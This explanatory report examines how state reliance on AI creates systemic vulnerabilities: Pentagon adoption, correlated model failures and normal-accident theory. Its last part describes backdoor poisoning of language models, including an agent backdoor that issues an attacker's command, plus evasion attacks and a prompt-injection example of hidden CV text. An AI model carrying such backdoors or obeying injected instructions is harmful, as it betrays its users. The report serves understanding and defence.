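# How reliance on AI can make states vulnerable, and how strategic competition weakens safeguards

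## How states came to rely on AI for their security

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human judgement, such as recognising a ship in a photograph, translating an intercepted call or drafting a plan. A state's security architecture is the linked forces, agencies, networks, suppliers and procedures it uses to detect threats, decide what to do and act. States now use AI in most parts of this architecture, which raises two concerns. A state that relies on AI for many functions may lose many of them at once through a single fault, attack or supplier's withdrawal. Rivalry between states, and between the companies that supply them, may also weaken the safeguards (tests, rules, reviews, technical limits and human checks) meant to prevent such a loss. Some argue instead that slow adoption is the greater danger, because adversaries will not wait to adopt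 AI.

### Where AI sits in the security architecture

Intelligence agencies collect more than their analysts can review. At a June 2026 event transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described fifty years of accumulated satellite imagery. He wants software to flag the anomalies so that each analyst becomes ten times as effective. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that Israel spent years using AI to sift intercepted communications before its war against Iran, and that NATO members use it to follow Russia's "shadow fleet" of oil tankers.

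Accounts of AI's role in targeting conflict. Michael said that a specialist group develops US target lists "independently of AI", and that the software advises on when to strike, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that AI was helping US forces identify potential targets in the war on Iran. In both accounts, the software is a decision-support system that ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person formally decides.

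Officials report the largest time savings in planning. Michael said that writing the orders for a conflict takes several weeks and a great deal of paper, and that the Pentagon wants to do it in an hour. A US Navy programme reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. In cyber defence, AI models find weaknesses in a network so that its owners can repair them. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the leader of a Pentagon team says that software the team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. These figures come from the people who run the projects. They measure time saved but not whether the plans are as good as the old ones.

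Unlike decision-support systems, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Michael's examples were a laser that shoots down a swarm of drones, with AI sorting the dangerous ones from the decoys, and an interceptor that fires automatically at a hypersonic missile ten minutes from a city. He raised these scenarios during a contract dispute, so they are better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to be free to do than of what it has deployed.

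Most military users of AI use it for office work. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes routine, document-heavy tasks in personnel, logistics and contracting. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Such work matters to security because contracting and logistics keep forces supplied, and faults in office software can spread before anyone notices them. Joe Kochan, who heads a consortium of defence contractors, said at the same Hudson Institute event that a government office had installed a language model to comply with cybersecurity rules, and that the model was stripping attachments from emails the office sent him without the senders noticing.

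### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

These examples involve different kinds of AI systems. A narrow system does one job. For example, software that identifies ships in radar images cannot write an order or search a network for intruders. When it fails, the damage starts with the one task it performs.

The most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time are called frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the leading ones could query large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse technical material, and help plan tasks with many steps, though with uneven results. This range appeals to ministries because they can buy one model and use it for intelligence, planning and personnel, although all three then use the same model.

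An AI agent is a model that has tools and a goal, and carries out a series of steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. A chatbot drafts a message, whereas an agent may also look up the recipient, send the message and file the reply. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents. Users can make these agents with little or no programming, and many may amount to a chatbot with a saved set of instructions, so the count shows how easily agents spread through an organisation but not how much authority people have given them.

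### Use and reliance

People rely on a system, rather than just use it, once they can no longer perform its function adequately without it. A simple test is to ask what would happen to the function if someone switched the system off for a week.

Without AI, staff would go back to spending 200 hours on the report to Congress, and it would arrive late, but little else would happen, so this is a case of use rather than reliance. The automatic missile interceptor is at the other extreme. Without AI, missile defense would fail at the first attack, because no crew could take over the interceptor's work in the time available.

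The submarine planning task is harder to classify. The old method took 160 hours, or four working weeks for one planner. A week's outage is a nuisance if the fleet's schedule still allows for that. But if commanders have come to expect a new plan every ten minutes, the old method is too slow, however well planners remember it. So reliance depends on the pace everyone else has adopted as well as the skills staff have kept, and it can grow without anyone deciding to rely on AI.

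States also lose fallbacks, often for sensible reasons. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into the department's main AI platform and set an end date for support of the existing application (CDAO, 2026). Users can now search in one convenient place, but they will lose a separate tool that might have kept working if the platform went down.

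The test has limits. A week without AI in peacetime differs from a week without it in a war, and nobody knows the answer for certain until they run the drill. The test also doesn't cover a system that stays on and gives wrong answers, as the email filter did.

The plainest testimony that a state has come to rely on AI for its security comes from Michael. Until early 2026, Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, was the only AI model authorised for classified Pentagon work. After the company asked about the use of its model in a military raid, Michael asked himself "what if this software went down" in the next fight. He took the question to the defence secretary and, according to Ma, recalled a "whoa moment" among the leadership at being "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Michael was in a public quarrel with Anthropic when he said this,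 and had reason to exaggerate. But officials do not usually volunteer that they have let such a dependence develop, and the government gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out, which suggests that it could not be replaced quickly.

### How far adoption has gone

The best-documented case of adoption is GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon gives its staff access to commercial AI models. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the platform opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, 54 days after the launch order. The paper's author works for Google's public-sector arm, a supplier to the platform. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged staff to use it, writing that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also promoted rapid adoption.

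The most often repeated figure is growth from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. It comes from Michael's remarks at the Hudson Institute, but neither number is clearly a count of daily users. He described the 80,000 only as users. He did say that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", but eleven days later the CDAO announced that just over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil since its launch, which includes anyone who logged in only once. Both statements can be true only if nearly everyone who had tried the platform used it every day, or if many people were using other AI tools. It is safer to read the 1.5 million as the number of people who had ever used the platform.

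Growth then seemed to stall. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly 1.7 million users at the start of July, and the Pentagon still gave 1.7 million at the end of August, when it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a more useful figure, because a weekly count is much less likely to include people who have lost interest. Two million is between half and two thirds of the workforce, depending on the estimate of its size.

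This resolves one of the two doubts Rogelberg (2026) raised in June in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, that fewer than half of Pentagon employees were using AI. Her other doubt remains, because there is little evidence on whether the resulting work is any good. She also reports that US federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70 per cent more than the year before, although five large agencies accounted for over half of reported use across the previous three years.

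Evidence from other states is thinner. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of public procurement requests from China's People's Liberation Army and found it testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, and target acquisition on land, at sea and in space. Procurement requests show what an army wants to buy, but they are poor evidence of what its units depend on. The American numbers are limited too, because a head count measures use rather than reliance. No comparable statistics on reliance exist for any state, so the case for it has to rest on particular functions and on testimony like Michael's.

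### Where the argument comes from

The worry that a military might lose control of its own technology is older than today's AI models. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, set it out in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted the United States' reasons for pursuing technological superiority over its adversaries, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Superiority helps to deter deliberate attacks but does not prevent accidents. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, he expected complex, opaque and interacting technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen effects and openings for sabotage. New technology also spreads, often to states that spend less on safety, and their accidents can cross borders.

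Danzig thought that restoring control over a technology after becoming dependent on it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, and cited the insecurity of digital networks as evidence. He also judged that keeping "humans in the loop", the usual reassurance, was of "little and declining benefit". He conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the size of the risks, so his report argues from precedent rather than measurement. "Error is as important as malevolence," he told Breaking Defense in an interview, *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018).

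Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, supplied the other half. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone employs a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that both categories look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation in turn shapes the technology. Their illustration of the first effect was the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still dispute how much the railways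 mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the second effect with a 2018 crash in which a car testing Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. A better vision system would not have removed that pressure. Regulators and courts can counter such pressure within a country, but no authority has the standing to do so between countries, which is why they considered the international problem harder.

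### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. States increasingly rely on AI to perform security functions.
2. AI failures can be shared across functions, because separate functions may depend on the same model, data or supplier.
3. Human control, meaning the ability of responsible people to understand, direct, stop and correct a system in time, weakens as reliance and the tempo of operations grow.
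4. Competition rewards those who field a system before its safeguards are ready.
5. Safeguards therefore weaken as the stakes rise.

The first three premises could hold for a state with no rivals. The last two explain why a state might recognize the problem and still fail to fix it.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. The first would be weakened if AI turned out to be mostly a convenience, as people who think the technology is overhyped would argue. A state could make the second false by keeping several independent suppliers, and Michael told an interviewer that he wanted all the leading companies on the same terms "because I need redundancy". He would also reject the third, at least for the United States, which he says uses AI to enhance human judgement. He says China may use it to replace officers whom its leaders do not trust, but the only evidence he offered about Chinese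 practice was the purges of its generals.

Annett and Giordano (2026), who work in the US defence establishment at the National Defense University, support the fourth premise. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, they warn that the drive to adopt AI faster can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation and debate. This is an informed judgement about incentives, and they do not present data on skipped tests.

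The argument is weakest at the "therefore" in the fifth premise. Commanders want weapons that work, and a system that fails in battle helps the enemy, so competition might push states to test more as the stakes rise. Whether it does depends on how soon a failure would show, who would bear the consequences, and how far behind each side thinks it is.

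## What makes a vulnerability systemic

The second premise of the argument is that one AI failure can affect separate security functions. A vulnerability is systemic when one fault, attack or withdrawal can impair many of them at once. Most weaknesses do not meet this test. For example, an unreliable translation tool in one intelligence unit is a problem for that unit, but it may be a systemic vulnerability if forty units rely on it, depending on what else they could use.

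### Four ways to lose a function

People often use "single point of failure" for several problems that have different remedies. Strictly, it means a part that has no substitute, so the function stops when the part fails. Such parts can be hard to spot. On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. Several supposedly independent lines had gone dead together, which looked like the start of an attack, so the command put bomber crews on alert until an aircraft circling near Thule reported that the base was intact. The lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A route that avoided the station would have removed the weakness.

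A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. In July 2022 the US Air Force and Navy grounded several types of aircraft, including F-35 fighters and T-38 trainers, because their ejection seats might contain defective cartridges from the same maker. These aircraft do not depend on one another to fly, and a larger fleet would not have helped if the extra aircraft had the same cartridges. The remedy is to make the systems differ in the part that could disable them all.

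In a cascade, one failure causes the next. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of hackers breaking into an energy network, which cuts the power to AI systems that process surveillance data. The AI systems stop even though nothing is wrong with them. A generator would help in this case, as would enough delay between the steps for someone to intervene.

The loss of a fallback does no visible harm at first. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars once satellite positioning seemed to have made it unnecessary. Ships navigated well in the years without that training, but the academy brought it back in 2015, partly out of worry that an enemy could disable the satellites.

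One AI model can create all of these problems. Suppose three agencies use the same model and have no other. The model is a single point of failure for each agency, and a bad update can cause a common-cause failure by disrupting all three at once. If one agency plans operations from another's AI-written summaries, an error in the summaries cascades into the plans. If the analysts who used to write the summaries have left, there is no fallback.

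### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

Redundancy means keeping several systems so that the loss of one does little harm. It works only if the systems tend to fail at different times. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much of the benefit a shared cause takes away. Let p be the probability that any one system fails in a given period, n the number of systems, and β the share of failures that have a common cause. Then:

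P(all n fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the probability that the common cause occurs, in which case every system fails. The second is the probability that all n systems fail in the same period for separate reasons.

A state might have one AI system each for intelligence, planning and cyber defence, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given month (p = 0.05, n = 3). If the failures are independent, β is zero and the chance of losing all three is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If a fifth of the failures have a common cause, β is 0.2. The chance of a common failure is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the chance of three independent failures is (0.8 × 0.05)³ = 0.000064. The total is about 0.010, or one in a hundred, which is about 80 times higher. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published measurements of p or β for a state's security systems.

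Almost all of that one in a hundred comes from the first term, which does not contain n. A fourth system would cut the independent figure from one in 8,000 to one in 160,000 but leave the other figure at one in a hundred. Halving β would reduce that second figure to about one in 200. If all three functions run on one model and every failure is a failure of that model, β is 1 and the chance of losing all three is one in 20, the same as the chance of losing one.

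The model is crude. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, points out that it ignores shared causes that disable only some of the systems, such as two of three. More detailed models give a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures.

Engineers also need evidence to set β, and the nuclear industry can draw on decades of failure records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups parts that are likely to fail together because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC has found that when a plant falls short of a requirement, the increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the added risk. Security agencies have not used today's AI long enough to have such records.

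### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent common-cause failure began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update to software that monitors Windows computers for intruders. The fault had nothing to do with AI. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several US states had trouble taking calls. Many of these organisations had little in common except that they had bought the same security software.

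In its own analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that required 21 inputs when the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they never required a particular value for the 21st input. The company sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

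So organisations can be exposed to the same failure without knowing it, and a product they bought for security can cause it. Diversity also helped, since Mac and Linux computers kept running. When an AI supplier changes a model, it similarly changes it for every customer on that version. Recovery could be easier with AI, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can restore the old version for everyone without sending out technicians. Detection could be much harder, because a model that has started to give worse answers looks the same as it did the day before, unlike a computer that has crashed.

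The outage is not evidence of whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, because all the machines that crashed were running the same code.

### Whether different AI models fail alike

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose their whole harvest to one disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) applies this idea of monoculture to software, using a theoretical model in which two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but their hires are worse overall when both use it than when neither does. This is because the second firm to choose relies on the same ranking, with the same mistakes, instead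 of making an independent judgement. Monoculture can therefore do harm even without an outage or attack.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms share a single algorithm. States can avoid the problem by using different models only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing records of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

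Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit by any standard. Still, 20 agencies that ranked threats this way would also be more likely to all place the same threat too low to look at than agencies with unrelated rankings.

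Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), two of whom had worked on the earlier papers, make the main counter-argument in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that models may agree on errors simply because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are plausible. When they reanalysed the same kinds of records and allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if all the models share a blind spot, it treats the question as hard and finds no monoculture. When they applied the method only to OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be alike, the correlation disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' models. In the larger and more varied set of models, some clustering by developer and model family remained.

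This dispute matters less to a defence ministry than to a statistician. If every model on the market misreads a certain kind of image, the ministry can't rely on any of them to interpret it, whether the cause is shared training or the difficulty of the image. The cause does affect the choice of remedy. Human analysts are a good fallback if people find the image easy, but if people find it hard too, the ministry needs another source of information.

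A more direct measure is how often all the available models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) put 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and found 17 (5.2 per cent) that every model got wrong. The average correlation between pairs of models would have predicted about 2 per cent. He explains the gap with a formula much like the beta-factor model. With probability π all m models fail together, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α, so the chance that all fail is π + (1 − π)α^m. As m grows, this chance falls towards π but never below it.

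Whether the questions were multiple-choice or open-ended made a large difference. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. Security work is mostly open-ended, since analysts are not given a list of possible explanations that includes the right one. However, Chen's counts are small, and a few errors in the answer key would look the same as questions that every model failed.

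Other measurements vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, a task close to intelligence assessment. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different task, while 28 pairings of other models averaged 0.90. In programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models fail in more distinct ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found the reverse for multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different measures (failing on the same input, and giving the same wrong answer), so both results may be right. β probably depends on which models are being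 compared and what job they are doing.

### Buying from several suppliers

Buying from several companies, as the Pentagon has begun to do with its move to eight suppliers, protects against some causes of failure. If one company goes bankrupt, withdraws its model or ships a bad update, a ministry can switch to another, provided that its staff and software are ready to.

Diversity works less well against errors. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which is about groups of AI agents that check one another's work, cites the experiment as a reason to measure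 diversity rather than assume it.

Recent results are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one experiment in which taking the majority vote of three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently, and the gain depended heavily on which models the researchers combined.

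The company behind a model is a poor guide to how much it differs from other models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's answers shared. They then tested whether pairs with more similar answers also picked the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, after adjusting for how often other models chose each wrong answer. Shared errors were 48 per cent lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar, though still above chance. Similarity in the meaning of the answers, which is closer to what a buyer would notice, had almost no power to predict shared errors. The compression measure's relationship with shared errors was modest, and clear on only four of the ten tests when each was analysed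 separately, but it suggests that a ministry could screen suppliers' models for such differences before buying.

Many causes of failure stay shared however many contracts a ministry signs:

- **Training and testing.** Companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base model, and check their products against the same tests, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out.
- **Incoming data.** The Federation of American Scientists lists commercial satellite feeds, contractors' datasets and contributions from allies among the sources that military AI depends on. If a feed is wrong, whether by accident or through a deliberate attack, every model that reads it starts from the same error.
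- **Infrastructure.** Rival models may run in the same cloud data centres and draw on the same power supply. Users may also reach them through one platform, as Pentagon staff do with GenAI.mil.
- **Instructions.** If an official asks three models the wrong question, or defines a target too broadly, all three work from the same mistake.

It also matters how a ministry uses the extra models. A spare helps only if someone notices that the first model has failed, which is easy in an outage and hard when the answers are wrong. Having the models check each other could reveal wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues found, when they used one model to grade others, that a model tends to mark as correct the mistakes it would have made itself. In a majority vote, weak models can also outvote a strong one. Chen tried 455 combinations of three models on a hard test and found that voting scored on average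 ten percentage points lower than the best of the three alone. When he matched the models for quality, a mixed group did slightly better than repeated answers from the best single model.

### Complexity and tight coupling

Each added model, monitor or cross-check is also another part that can interact with the rest. Such interactions are central to *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how complex they are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, processes are linked so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others.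 A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A breach floods the valley before anyone can stop it, but engineers know the few ways a dam can fail. Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even though they may be rare.

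Perrow argued that adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because they make the system more complex. A minor example is the AI email filter that stripped out attachments, which was itself a cybersecurity measure. He also saw a conflict in how to run such systems. Because they are complex, people on the spot need the freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires fixed procedures and central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both.

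Jackson (2026) applies normal accident theory to AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND. He concludes that governments should expect normal AI accidents, because people are adding unpredictable, fast-acting software to systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. He expects most of these accidents to fall short of catastrophe, but worries that many smaller incidents could use up much of what a country gains from AI, so that a slower adopter with better risk management might come out ahead.

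Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow too pessimistic. They studied organisations that, by his account, should have had frequent accidents but did not, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these "high-reliability organisations", leaders put safety ahead of output, crews trained constantly, and people checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. Authority also shifted with the situation. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. This flexibility partly resolves the conflict Perrow saw between improvisation and central control.

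The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the Berkeley group, because the nuclear forces had money, discipline and layers of backup, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. But in the archives he found a long series of near misses, which commanders had played down and so learned little from.

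Strategic Air Command kept a bomber flying near Thule so that, if contact with the radar there failed again, the crew could say whether the base was under attack. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber was there to guard against false alarms, but a nuclear explosion could have caused a very convincing one, because headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and detected a nuclear blast at Thule, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

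Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow and that luck had played a part. Defenders of the high-reliability view can answer that none of the near misses ended in war, which is what good organisation is supposed to achieve. There are too few cases to tell how much of this was due to luck.

Neither side was studying AI, but the Berkeley findings suggest what it would take to use AI safely in a complex, tightly coupled system. Carrier crews practise for years with equipment that changes slowly, and they see at once when a landing goes wrong. Staff who use AI models get a new version every few months, often with different weaknesses, and may never find out that a model's summary left something out.

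## Attacks on AI systems that states depend on

Engineers can treat the timing of accidental failures as random. But an adversary can look for a weakness that several systems share and wait to exploit it until the state most needs those systems, so peacetime failure rates are a poor predictor of wartime failures.

AI systems run on ordinary servers and networks and have the usual weaknesses of software, along with some of their own. An adversary can tamper with a model's training data (data poisoning), give it inputs designed to be misclassified (evasion), hide instructions in content it processes (prompt injection), or steal or copy the model itself.

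### Data poisoning

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly taken from the public web. In post-training, they use smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A poisoner plants material in the training data, usually to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass them.

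Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

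The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of its training text, but this did not protect it. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

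Souly and colleagues tested a simple backdoor in the 72 models, which made them produce gibberish that users would notice at once. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Frontier models are also much larger than the largest model they tested, which had 13 billion parameters. In its account of the study, Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data at all. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their poison before defenders inspect the data and the finished model.

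*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard it is to get material into training data by posting comments on public web pages. Of the pages sampled, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. Text-extraction software kept 72 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do that. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and the poisoned documents in the earlier study were many times longer, so 250 comments might not be enough.

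Sabotage that is more useful to an attacker seems to require much more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing, then put the models through clean post-training. When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, their largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts containing a trigger that could occur naturally in the victim's files. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so tests of ability would not have exposed them.

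However, 0.1 per cent of the text in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run.

The two studies differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better as models grew, up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor, and found that larger models kept less of that preference after fine-tuning. The results may differ because a backdoor and a preference are different kinds of behaviour. Neither team tested a model anywhere near frontier size.

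An attacker who can reach a later stage needs less material. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts, which can help hide an intruder. Many organisations also have a model look up documents before it answers, and an attacker can poison those documents without touching the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five malicious documents for each targeted question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This is a problem for intelligence agencies because much of what they collect was written by their adversaries.

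A backdoor introduced during pretraining could reach every product built on the model, whereas poisoned documents in one agency's library affect only the systems that use that library. The same poisoned web pages could also end up in several companies' training data. According to Nguyen's *Securing Intelligence*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that data of compromised or uncertain origin is a critical risk to national security supply chains.

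### Inputs that cause misclassification

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's input to cause an error, without changing the model itself. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition model misclassify it. Other models, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the altered pictures too. Later researchers caused similar errors by putting stickers on real road signs.

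An attacker with a copy of the model can work out which changes to an image will fool it. An attacker without a copy may only need to submit images and see the model's answers, and some attackers need no access. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which US marines tried to reach a robot without its camera detecting them. Engineers had spent days training the software on marines walking around. Two of the marines somersaulted towards the robot, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight marines who took part, though a human sentry would presumably have noticed the box.

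Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, which can fool both human observers and AI models. Human observers don't all make the same mistakes, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a disguise that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running the same software until someone updates it. The disguise may also fool other suppliers' models, which often make the same mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

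How well such attacks work in war is uncertain. Most published experiments use civilian models, and a pattern that works in a laboratory may fail at another distance or angle, or in bad weather. Defenders can also check the camera's result against radar or infrared data, so an attacker would have to fool several sensors at once.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats them as orders. The attacker only needs a way to put text in front of the model, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the article, by David C, one of its technical directors, in December 2025.

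The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands separate from data, so the database never runs what a visitor types. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and outside material as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize their own instructions, or mark outside text as data, but this only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that the problem may never be "totally mitigated".

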